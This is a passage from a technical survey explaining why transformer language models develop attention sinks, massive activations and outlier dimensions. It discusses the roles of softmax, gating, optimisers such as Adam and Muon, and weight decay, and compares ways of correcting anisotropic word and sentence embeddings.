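SwiGLU's squaring mechanism explains how the spike arises in current Llama and Qwen models, but other designs can produce similar spikes. GeLU feed-forward blocks don't multiply two projections of the input, yet their spikes were almost as large. Linear blocks and attention produced smaller spikes that built up gradually over many layers.

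Increasing head size from 8 to 128 dimensions raised the share of heads with a sink from 4.1% to 46.0%. This also made the model larger and better, but the model with 512 small heads has the same total number of dimensions as the baseline and still has far fewer sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that a wide head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys.

A gate multiplies a head's output by a number, so a gate near zero switches the head off. When gates on each head or channel depended on the current hidden state, they almost eliminated both sinks and spikes. Fixed gates and gates that depended only on position hardly reduced the sinks. Heads evidently have to switch off in some contexts and not in others, and without a gate they do this by attending to a sink.

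### Why softmax attention needs a sink

The weights in softmax attention always add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, used this intuition to prove a theorem about a small artificial task. Each sequence starts with a marker that has no content, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. The model must output the average of the content tokens so far at the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

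If a one-layer model puts a substantial share of its attention on content tokens at a position where it should output zero, their value vectors have to be close to zero. But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it has to pass on those tokens' content. So at the other positions, almost all the attention must go to the marker, whose value can safely be zero. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some position.

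Ran-Milo also constructed a model with ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, that solves the task perfectly without a sink. Trained models behaved as predicted. Gu and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. With sigmoid attention, 0.4% of heads had a sink when the weights didn't have to add up to 1, compared with 30% when the weights were normalised. At 1 billion parameters, the model without normalisation had almost no sinks and no massive activations, and its loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax.

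Some real heads do something similar to the artificial task. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker's value vector is the shortest in the example, so attending to it changes the hidden state very little.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks have a more general purpose, which is to limit the averaging that leads to rank collapse. They bound how strongly one token can affect another by adding up all the paths between them through the layers, where each path's weight is the product of its attention weights. If every head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, only 20% is left for the others, so a path with three steps between other tokens keeps less than 1% of its weight ($0.2^3 = 0.008$).

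To test this in Gemma 7B, "Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" changes one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measures how far the change spreads. It spreads much more when the start marker is removed. But removing the marker also damages a model that has always seen it. In one of the paper's small models, trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the attention sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma could therefore be a result of this damage.

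Barbero and colleagues also expected larger models to have more sinks, because changes can spread along more paths. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the start marker more than 80% of their attention rises from 46% with 8 billion parameters to 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. This fits their account, but also the simpler idea that larger models have more specialised heads, whose functions aren't needed in most texts.

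Studies disagree on whether sinks depend on context length. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with texts of 128 tokens but many with longer texts. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the share of heads with a sink barely changed with the maximum length, from 42% at 256 tokens to 46% at 4,096. The small models were trained on only 5 billion tokens, a twentieth as many as the large ones, so longer texts may make sinks appear sooner without being necessary for them.

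### What the objective contributes

Attention sinks result from the training objective and softmax together. Predicting text well requires heads that act in some contexts and stay idle in others. Softmax attention meets this requirement with a sink, but a gate or unnormalised attention meets it without one. The architecture also determines how a model forms the sink, since massive activations depend on the design of the residual stream and the normalisation.

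Changing the training data or the loss mostly moves the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the share of heads with a sink on the first token rose from 18% to 27%. When they randomised the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second. A fixed token in second or third place also attracted the sink. When they excluded the first few tokens from the loss as prediction targets, the sink and the massive activations appeared among those tokens instead of only on the first. These results suggest that training tends to put the sink where it interferes least with prediction, but they provide no evidence that word frequency is responsible.

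One change to the loss had a much larger effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model whose loss counted only predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%, while the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words when the context is short. However, they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and the loss had never counted this model's predictions at such early positions. There might still be sinks at the later positions, which the loss did count.

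Whatever the explanation, this model was still learning to predict the next token, so the size of a massive activation depends on details of the loss unrelated to word frequencies. Massive activations also occur without next-token prediction. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in two vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP, the second of which learns to match images with captions. They appeared at varying image patches instead of a fixed first position, and setting them to their average values in CLIP hardly changed its accuracy. MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches, had none, but one of its coordinates was large at every patch. The three models have similar architectures, so the objective may influence whether a vision transformer has extreme values at a few patches or at all of them, although other differences in training could also be responsible.

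## What do the optimiser and the course of training contribute?

A massive activation or an outlier dimension is an extreme value in a particular coordinate. The training loss doesn't refer to coordinates, and most of the architecture treats them all alike, but the optimiser does not. It is therefore the leading candidate for explaining which coordinates carry a dominant direction, and it also affects how large the values grow. Whether the direction exists at all is a separate question, because a vector can be just as long when it is spread over all coordinates.

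### Why no coordinate should stand out

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, start from a symmetry. Take a rotation matrix $R$ and change every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it, as follows:

$$W_{\text{write}} \to R\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}\,R^\top.$$

Because $R^\top R$ is the identity, the two changes cancel and the model makes exactly the same predictions, although every hidden state now has different coordinates. This works as long as the normalisation uses one scale for the whole vector. LayerNorm slightly breaks this symmetry because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own weight.

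Plain gradient descent (SGD) preserves the symmetry. If $G$ is the gradient for $W_{\text{read}}$, the gradient for the rotated matrix is $GR^\top$, and

$$W_{\text{read}}R^\top - \eta\,GR^\top = (W_{\text{read}} - \eta\,G)\,R^\top.$$

Rotating before training gives the same result as rotating afterwards. So if the random starting weights favour no direction, a dominant direction is equally likely to point anywhere, and nearly all directions involve many coordinates.

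Adam breaks the symmetry because it rescales each parameter's gradient separately. Its first step moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size. A gradient of $(1, 0)$ therefore produces a step of length $\eta$. Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, which produces a step of length $1.41\,\eta$.

To detect preferred coordinates, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They computed it over the $d$ coordinates $x_i$ of one hidden state, whose average is $\mu$:

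$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\big)^2}.$$

A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, and a vector with nearly all its length in one coordinate has a kurtosis of about $d$. (Some papers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis.) In a language model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis of the hidden states was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

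The researchers then looked for the cause of the outliers by elimination. Replacing LayerNorm with a single-scale normalisation left the outliers in place. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, which suggests that rounding errors were not the cause either.

The most informative experiment inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks during training. In one model, all blocks used the same rotation. In another, each read from and write to the residual stream had its own. Both models learned as well as the ordinary model, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. But with a shared rotation, the outliers reappeared at full strength in the coordinates that the blocks used, while with separate rotations, only slightly heavy tails remained. The preference for particular coordinates therefore arises when many layers store their weights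 in the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed Adam, the strongest remaining coordinate-dependent operation.

Rotating a set of vectors changes their kurtosis but not their lengths, cosines or PC1 share, so a model with a kurtosis of 3 can still have a dominant direction.

### Training with other optimisers

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD model reached the same loss, though it needed about 16 times as many steps, so the difference isn't due to a worse model.

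This is good evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model, but it doesn't show how. Adam's first step changes all coordinates by about the same amount, which would spread a direction across many coordinates rather than concentrate it in a few. Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimiser designed to keep Adam's speed without its bias towards the coordinate axes. OrthoAdam multiplies each parameter's gradient by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam, and rotates the resulting step back. The paper combines it with a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than 1. The table gives results for a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, averaged over layers.

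| Softmax | Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens | Largest value, first token | Largest value, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 22.9 | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Modified | Adam | 22.7 | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 968 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 433 |
| Modified | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10 | 7 | 318 | 262 |

The modified softmax mostly shrinks the extreme values at the first token, as expected if those values help create attention sinks, while OrthoAdam mostly evens out the coordinates at later tokens. This supports treating massive activations and outlier dimensions as separate phenomena, at least in GPT-2. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing, but combining it with the modified softmax reduced kurtosis to 4 at the first token and 7 at later ones.

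The symmetry argument doesn't predict this dependence on the softmax. Neither version of softmax depends on the choice of coordinates for the residual stream, so OrthoAdam should have removed the preference with either one. Either something else in the ordinary-softmax models still treats coordinates differently, or the random rotations don't completely remove Adam's preference.

Kaul and colleagues varied only the optimiser in shorter runs that all used the modified softmax and a single-scale normalisation. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 71 with RMSProp (which also rescales each parameter separately), 5 with SGD plus momentum and 3 with OrthoAdam. SGD ran for eight times as many steps as the others and ended with a slightly lower perplexity than Adam.

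These runs allow a rough estimate of whether the vectors became shorter or only more evenly spread across their coordinates. In a vector of 768 coordinates with a kurtosis of 3, the largest value is typically about 3.3 times the root mean square, so OrthoAdam's largest value of 44 implies a length of about 370. Adam's largest value of 432 and kurtosis of 140 suggest a length of about 660. On this estimate, rotating Adam's coordinates reduced the largest value tenfold but the length by less than half. SGD plus momentum, with a largest value of 18, gives a length of about 150, so the choice of optimiser can affect a vector's length as well as how evenly it is spread.

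Normalisation with a separate weight for each coordinate can also favour particular coordinates, as Adam's scaling does. When Kaul and colleagues added such weights to the OrthoAdam model, kurtosis went back up to 381. Elhage and colleagues were right that these weights aren't necessary for outliers, since outliers survived without them. But the weights can be sufficient, and an experiment that removes them while keeping Adam's scaling can't show this.

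In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues removed several causes at once in a much larger run, training a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. They used Muon, an optimiser that works on whole matrices and replaces a gradient matrix $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ with approximately $UV^\top$. Rotating $G$ rotates this step in the same way, so Muon preserves the rotational symmetry. They also used a single-scale normalisation. Because they kept Adam for the embeddings, they added a learned matrix after the embedding table and another before the unembedding to spread out any outliers that arose there.

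In shorter runs on 100 billion tokens, switching the optimiser from Adam to Muon only reduced excess kurtosis from 1,819 to 1,575. Adding one of the two architectural changes to Muon reduced it to 67 or 703, depending on which, and adding both reduced it to 0.04. Kurtosis also stayed low throughout the full run. None of the runs combined Adam with both architectural changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much Muon itself contributed.

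Training a language model at this scale therefore does not inevitably produce the usual outliers. The outlier-free model still had attention sinks. In the Adam model, sink heads gave most ordinary tokens strongly negative attention scores, while in the outlier-free model the scores of sinks and other tokens were more balanced. Without outliers, the model also tolerated rounding its weights and activations to 4 bits much better, averaging 35.7 on ten benchmarks compared with 26.5 for the Adam model. At full precision it scored slightly lower, 44.4 against 45.9.

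Adam and LayerNorm can explain why Pythia-12B's word-frequency baseline gradually moved into a few dozen coordinates of the last layer. Pythia was trained with both, and both favour individual coordinates. The loss doesn't explain this concentration, but it does explain the baseline itself, which lowers the loss whichever coordinates it occupies.

### Chance picks the coordinates early

If the architecture treats coordinates alike, the ones that become extreme should differ from run to run. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) confirmed this in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* by comparing three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third.

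Within a run, the top coordinates settle early. In the first Pythia copy, the three coordinates that ranked highest at the end of training were already the top three at about step 4,000 of 143,000. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the largest value moved from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000 of 40,000.

The gap between these coordinates and the rest develops much later. In Pythia-410M, the top three accounted for 55% of the squared length of the sink token's vector at step 16,000 and 99% by the end of training. The top three grew and then declined slightly, while other large coordinates gradually shrank. The top three gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so their growth was not simply a transfer from the others. McClendon and colleagues could not determine why some large coordinates stay large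 and others shrink.

The three surviving coordinates partly substitute for one another. At step 16,000, zeroing any one of them reduced the average share of attention on the sink by at most 0.015, but zeroing all three reduced it by 0.08. Zeroing a single coordinate is therefore a poor test of whether a model depends on the direction.

### What a long vector does to the gradient

Random choice among coordinates doesn't explain why the values become so large. Each block normalises its input, so once the massive values dominate a hidden state, making them larger barely changes what the next block computes. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the reason in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients during training.

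If position $t$ gives attention $a_{ts}$ to token $s$, the head's output there contains $a_{ts}v_s$, where $v_s$ is the token's value vector. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the value vector is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t.$$

An attention sink thus collects gradients from every position that attends to it. Suppose 2,000 positions each give half their attention to the first token. The weighted sum of the $g_t$ would be 1,000 times as long as a single one if they were all equal, but only about $\sqrt{2{,}000 \times 0.25} \approx 22$ times as long if they were independent with an average of zero.

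Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. They measured it in models they trained and in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At the normalised input to the attention block, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average over the next 31 positions.

A long hidden state weakens this gradient before it returns to the residual stream. RMSNorm ignores length, so if a vector is twice as long, the same small nudge changes its direction, and hence the block's input, half as much. In general,

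$$|\nabla_x L| \le \frac{\gamma_{\max}\,|g_y|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)},$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $g_y$ is the gradient at the normalised output, $\gamma_{\max}$ is the magnitude of the largest normalisation weight, and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the length of $x$ divided by $\sqrt d$. To guarantee that the returning gradient stays below some level $\tau$, it is enough that $\mathrm{rms}(x) \ge \gamma_{\max}|g_y|/\tau$. Chen and colleagues propose that massive activations develop because they hold this gradient down.

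If so, weakening the gradient in another way should make massive activations smaller. The paper's method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector $v$ by $|v|^2/(|v|^2+C)$, where $C$ is a learned constant. This mainly affects sink tokens, because their value vectors are unusually short. For example, when $|v|^2$ is a ninth of $C$, the gradient shrinks tenfold in every direction perpendicular to $v$. In a 300-million-parameter model, V-scale cut the median gradient ratio from about 40 to 5.6. The sinks remained, but the first token's hidden states became much shorter.

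V-scale also shrinks the value vectors, so Chen and colleagues trained a control that used ordinary values in the forward pass and V-scale's derivative in the backward pass. Massive activations shrank about as much as they did with V-scale. The control has the same forward computation and loss as the baseline, so the size of massive activations depends on how training proceeds, not only on what the trained network requires. The control doesn't isolate pressure on the hidden state, because the altered gradient also changes how the value matrix learns from sink tokens, which could separately affect massive activations.

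The proposal also lacks a reason for training to keep gradients small, since the loss contains no reward for it. Geometry offers one possibility. A normalised block is insensitive to its input's length, so the gradient it sends back is perpendicular to $x$, and moving perpendicular to a vector always lengthens it:

$$|x - \eta g|^2 = |x|^2 + \eta^2|g|^2.$$

Large gradients would lengthen the vector quickly, which would shrink the gradients and slow the growth. This is only a heuristic, because training updates the weights and changes the hidden states only indirectly.

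McClendon and colleagues tested the predicted inverse relationship between gradient and rms by zeroing one large coordinate at a time in their 51-million-parameter model. The product of gradient and rms stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, which they take as support for the prediction. This is a weak test, because zeroing the largest coordinate changed the rms by only about 5%, so the product would have varied little even if the gradient had not depended on the rms at all.

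### Growth against weight decay

The bound sets a minimum length but no maximum. McClendon and colleagues argue that weight decay supplies the limit. AdamW, the version of Adam they used, shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w).$$

Here $w$ contains the weights that write to one coordinate, $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam's rescaling, and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. For small steps, the weights grow when $-\,w\cdot\tilde g/|w|^2$ is greater than $\lambda$ and shrink when it is less.

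In Pythia-410M, this growth rate was about 0.0001 for the large coordinates when computed from raw gradients, far below the weight decay coefficient of 0.01. With an approximation of Adam's rescaling, it was above 0.01 for the large coordinates and near zero for randomly chosen ones. Without Adam's rescaling, weight decay would therefore apparently erode the massive activations.

To test whether weight decay limits the overall scale, McClendon and colleagues took their 51-million-parameter model near its peak and trained copies with and without decay for another 8,000 steps. Without decay, the median magnitude of the coordinates at the sink token kept rising. With decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the normal, falling schedule. The copies shared the same starting point and data order, so decay must have caused the difference. The largest coordinate was noisier,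 and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling.

They also varied the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.4. Stronger decay brought the peak forward and made it lower, with the height proportional to about $\lambda^{-0.51}$ to $\lambda^{-0.57}$, depending on the estimate. A simple model gives almost the same exponent. Let the activation's size $m$ be proportional to $|w|$, and let the push to grow weaken as $c/m$ for some constant $c$. Then

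$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \eta\left(\frac{c}{m} - \lambda m\right),$$

and growth stops at $m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$. Quadrupling the decay coefficient halves the peak. While $m$ is small, decay hardly matters and $m$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$, which is how $|w|$ grew before the peak.

The good fit doesn't single out the gradient-sink explanation, because weights with no connection to attention sinks could follow the same law. If each update had a constant length $\eta u$ and were perpendicular to $w$, it would add $\eta^2u^2$ to $|w|^2$, while decay would remove about $2\eta\lambda|w|^2$. The two balance at $|w| = u\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, with the same dependence on $\lambda$ and the same $\sqrt t$ growth beforehand.

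The balance also does not explain the decline after the peak. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the length of the weights still rose from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. These figures imply that the activation fell from about 45 to 37 and that something other than shrinking weights caused the drop.

An activation of 45 is also below the usual threshold of 100, and the largest coordinates in this small model form a continuum with the others. The link with weight decay probably extends to larger models, since removing weight decay roughly tripled the largest activation in the 7-billion-parameter experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. There is no similar support yet for the exact scaling law.

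### Collapse, expansion and compression

Following a few coordinates doesn't reveal how evenly a model uses the rest of the space. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this with RankMe, an effective number of directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along principal component $i$, then

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

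The measure equals 2 when two directions have equal variance and 1.4 when the variance is split 90–10. Li and colleagues applied it to the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each of 15,000 web texts. Using the final token avoids the first token's massive activations. The measure also excludes the shared mean because it is based on variances.

In both Pythia and OLMo-2 models, RankMe fell quickly while the learning rate was ramping up, then rose two- to threefold, and later fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The loss decreased almost steadily throughout. In the Pythia models, agreement with the statistics of short word sequences in the training data peaked near the end of the rise in RankMe. Accuracy on factual questions improved mostly during the later fall, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that such links are correlational.

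To find a cause, they analysed a toy model with a linear feature layer, a linear classifier and cross-entropy loss, trained by gradient descent. It reproduced all three phases only when some classes were more common than others and the features had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When either condition was missing, the representation expanded and levelled off.

In this toy model, frequent classes separate first and occupy the leading directions. The features then expand as predictions for those classes become more confident. When the rare classes start to separate, no unused dimensions remain, so the model reuses existing directions. It learns faster along stronger directions, so the strongest direction gains the most variance.

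The best test of the objective account would be to train on tokens of equal frequency, and this is a small version of that experiment. The toy model has no attention or normalisation and is trained without Adam, so none of these is necessary for variance to concentrate in a few directions. The model doesn't explain a shared mean, and nobody has yet shown that equalising token frequencies would prevent the compression in a real language model.

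Most of the useful information lay outside the leading directions. Keeping only the top ten principal components cut Pythia-1B's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 84% to 23%, whereas removing the top components had little effect.

The geometry changed again when the objective changed after pretraining. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RankMe rose during fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The data changed along with the objective, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

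### Do gradients reinforce directions that already dominate?

Bernas and colleagues propose a feedback loop that would start early in training. In their account, frequent tokens stay close to a typical position, and over such short distances the surface containing the representations is nearly flat. A token that moves a small distance $r$ along the surface departs from the tangent plane by a distance roughly proportional to $r^2$. On a circle of radius 1, moving 0.1 along the curve takes a point only about 0.005 away from the tangent line.

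The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of its input and the gradient at its output. Inputs that vary mostly within the plane should therefore produce weight updates mostly within the plane. Those updates would make the model rely more on the same directions, which would strengthen later gradients along them. However, the mathematics gives only upper limits for the updates within and outside the plane, and the ratio of those limits doesn't show that the updates within it are actually larger.

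Bernas and colleagues first measured how much token embeddings move between checkpoints after the early phase of training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, which predict the next token, the average distance from a token's mean position had a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency, so frequent tokens tended to move less, as predicted. In two versions of EuroBERT, which fills in masked tokens, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues regard EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect and suggest that its balanced mix of languages may explain this, but the correlation of 0.1 is in the opposite direction to their prediction.

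The result for next-token predictors also has a simpler explanation. Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens relative to those of frequent ones, an imbalance that Coupled Adam was designed to remove. This would make rare embeddings move more even without a curved surface.

For the second test, Bernas and colleagues took the leading principal components of early hidden states in ten models and compared the gradient energy along them with the energy in perpendicular subspaces of the same dimension. The leading directions usually had far more energy per dimension, often at least ten times as much early in training. This advantage usually shrank later, for example from about 21-fold to 1.6-fold in the last layer of EuroBERT-610M.

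Each comparison used only 20 random subspaces, so the smallest possible p-value was $1/21 \approx 0.048$. Many results reached that limit, and the large ratios make chance an unlikely explanation. The bigger problem is that the random subspaces matched the leading directions in number of dimensions but not in variance. Even if the gradients at a layer's output were unrelated to its inputs, the energy along each direction would be proportional to the variance of the inputs there. Principal components have the most variance by definition, so they should have more energy than random subspaces with or without a feedback loop.

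A third test removed the leading directions from the gradients and measured how much more even the gradients became. This usually made them more even than removing a matched subspace did, but late in training it made them slightly less even in the last layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The test measured the anisotropy of gradients, which may differ from that of hidden states.

Bernas and colleagues infer that anisotropy forms mainly in the early phase and then persists. The RankMe measurements don't fit that inference well, at least for the last layer, where representations collapse early, then expand for a long time before variance concentrates again. Adding the feedback to one copy of a model and suppressing it in another copy from the same checkpoint would be a better test than measuring gradients in models that are already anisotropic.

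## Are the directions dispensable, and do they carry meaning after all?

Researchers often describe dominant directions as artefacts, by-products of training that a model would be better without. A direction is an artefact only if removing it, or preventing it from forming, doesn't make the model worse. But there are several ways to remove or prevent a direction, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is an artefact.

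### Deleting, correcting and never forming

The word-frequency baseline shows why. Suppose the final hidden state is $h = c + g(x)$, where the constant $c$ supplies each token's log frequency and $g(x)$ adjusts for the context $x$.

Deleting $c$ from a finished model can damage its predictions. In the earlier example, the context "The meeting is on" raises the probability of "Monday" a thousandfold, from 0.01% to 10%. Suppose it also raises the probability of "Whitsunday" ten-thousandfold, from 0.00001% to 0.1%. The intact model makes "Monday" 100 times as likely as "Whitsunday". Without $c$, only the two multipliers remain, so "Whitsunday" becomes 10 times as likely as "Monday". Zeroing the last-layer outlier dimensions did similar damage in most of the models that Macocco and colleagues tested.

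One can also subtract $c$ from copies of the model's hidden states before comparing them. This can't harm the model's predictions, and the cosines then depend only on $g(x)$. Delisle and Tan did this when they trained autoencoders without PC1, adding the component back before the model continued.

Finally, one can train a model that never develops $c$. An output bias for each token could store the log frequencies instead, and the predictions would be just as good. Massive activations are also replaceable, since several of Sun, Canziani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models did well without large spikes.

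The same direction is therefore essential to the finished model, unhelpful when comparing vectors, and unnecessary in a model with a different design. Damage from deleting a direction shows that the other weights have come to depend on it, but not that every good model needs it. If removing it from copied vectors improves a comparison, that shows only that it was unhelpful for that comparison. Training a model without the direction is the best test of whether it is dispensable, provided that the change to training alters little else.

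### Correcting word vectors

The best-known correction of copied vectors is the all-but-the-top procedure, which Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, designed for static word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe. It starts by subtracting the mean $\bar w$ of all the word vectors. It then finds the principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of what remains and removes the top $D$ of them from every vector:

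$$w' = (w - \bar w) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(v_i \cdot (w-\bar w)\big)\, v_i.$$

Their rule of thumb is to remove about one component per 100 dimensions, so about three from a 300-dimensional vector. The leading components largely follow word frequency. With these components removed, the vectors did better on tasks such as judging word similarity and sorting words into categories.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate represent word frequency and the other two represent meaning, with "ice" at $(4, 3, 0)$, "glacier" at $(-4, 3, 0)$ and "with" at $(4, 0, 3)$. The cosine between "ice" and "glacier" is −0.28, while the cosine between "ice" and "with" is 0.64 only because both words are common. Removing the first coordinate changes these cosines to 1 and 0, respectively.

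The procedure also has a theoretical motivation, which involves the partition function from the isotropy measures. For $n$ word vectors and a unit vector $q$,

$$Z(q) = \sum_w \exp(q \cdot w) \approx n + q \cdot \sum_w w + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w (q \cdot w)^2.$$

Subtracting the mean makes the second term zero, and removing the strongest components makes the third vary less with direction. Together, these steps make $Z$ nearly constant.

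Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, point out that this mean counts every vocabulary entry once. "The" makes up about 6% of English text and "isotropy" about three words in a hundred million, yet both have the same influence on $\bar w$. The result is mostly an average of rare words. They weight each word by its frequency $p(w)$ instead, both in the mean and in the covariance matrix:

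$$\mu = \sum_w p(w)\,w, \qquad C = \sum_w p(w)\,(w-\mu)(w-\mu)^\top.$$

Their method then whitens the vectors, rescaling them along the principal axes of $C$ so that the weighted variance is 1 in every direction. This shrinks the strong directions without removing any of them.

The table shows scores on STS-B, a benchmark that compares the cosines between sentence vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences are. Each sentence vector is the average of the sentence's word or token vectors.

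| Correction | GloVe | Word2Vec | BERT base | RoBERTa base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 | 63.8 | 60.8 |
| Subtract the mean, all words equal | 45.2 | 55.9 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Subtract the mean, weighted by frequency | 52.3 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| All-but-the-top | 54.3 | 57.0 | – | – |
| Whiten, all words equal | 52.2 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Whiten, weighted by frequency | 66.9 | 66.5 | 64.9 | 65.6 |

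All-but-the-top improved GloVe by 8 points but did not improve Word2Vec. Frequency-weighted whitening was the best of these corrections for all four models, though it improved BERT by only about a point.

Subtracting the mean changed most scores by 2 points or less, although the frequency-weighted version added 6 points for GloVe. The effects are small partly because the benchmark measures correlation, which doesn't change when every cosine rises by the same amount. The mean affects the score only to the extent that it raises some cosines more than others, because some vectors are shorter or point closer to its direction.

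The large gains for GloVe and Word2Vec probably come partly from changing how much each word counts, not only from suppressing a non-semantic direction. Yokoi and colleagues show that after weighted whitening, rarer words have longer vectors. In a sentence that contains both "the" and "isotropy", the average word vector therefore depends mostly on "isotropy". This reweighting would help even if no direction dominated.

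The ordinary mean of hidden states is already weighted by word frequency, because a sample of running text contains "the" thousands of times. (For the rows that treat all words equally, the researchers had to scale each of BERT's and RoBERTa's vectors by the inverse of its word's frequency.) The mean of an embedding table is unweighted, so it can differ a lot from the mean of the vectors that enter the model.

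They also propose frequency-weighted measures of symmetry. Across a collection of original and corrected word vectors, the weighted evenness of variance had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the STS-B score, while the correlations for average cosine and IsoScore were close to zero. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because some of the vectors had been corrected in ways that raise its score.

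Success on similarity tasks doesn't carry over to all other tasks. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that whitening made sentence embeddings worse for classification, and that its effect in general depended on the model and the task. Cosine similarity gives every direction a fixed weight, but a trained classifier can learn to ignore a useless direction, so it gains little from whitening. It may even do worse, because whitening also amplifies the weakest directions, many of which may be noise.

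### Frequency affects more than one direction

Frequency can also distort similarity in ways that removing a direction doesn't fix. A transformer produces a vector for each use of a word. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that the vectors of words rare in the training data vary less across uses and make the words easier to identify.

Suppose a word's cloud has a centre of length 1 and a mean squared distance from the centre of $s_w^2$. By the same algebra as for the shared mean, two random uses of the word have an average cosine of about $1/(1+s_w^2)$. This is 0.8 for a tight cloud with $s_w^2 = 0.25$ and 0.5 for a loose one with $s_w^2 = 1$. A threshold for "same meaning" that suits common words would then be too lenient for rare ones. Subtracting one vector from every hidden state doesn't change the size of any cloud.

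This has social consequences, because the names and places of some groups appear less often in training text. According to *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, the distortions disproportionately affect under-represented populations, such as those in South America and Africa. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) cites an earlier finding that measures of gender bias based on static word vectors can also depend spuriously on how common the words are.

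### Why classifiers favour uneven variance

So far, the evidence favours removing dominant directions from copied vectors, at least for measuring similarity. The case for keeping anisotropy rests mainly on classification.

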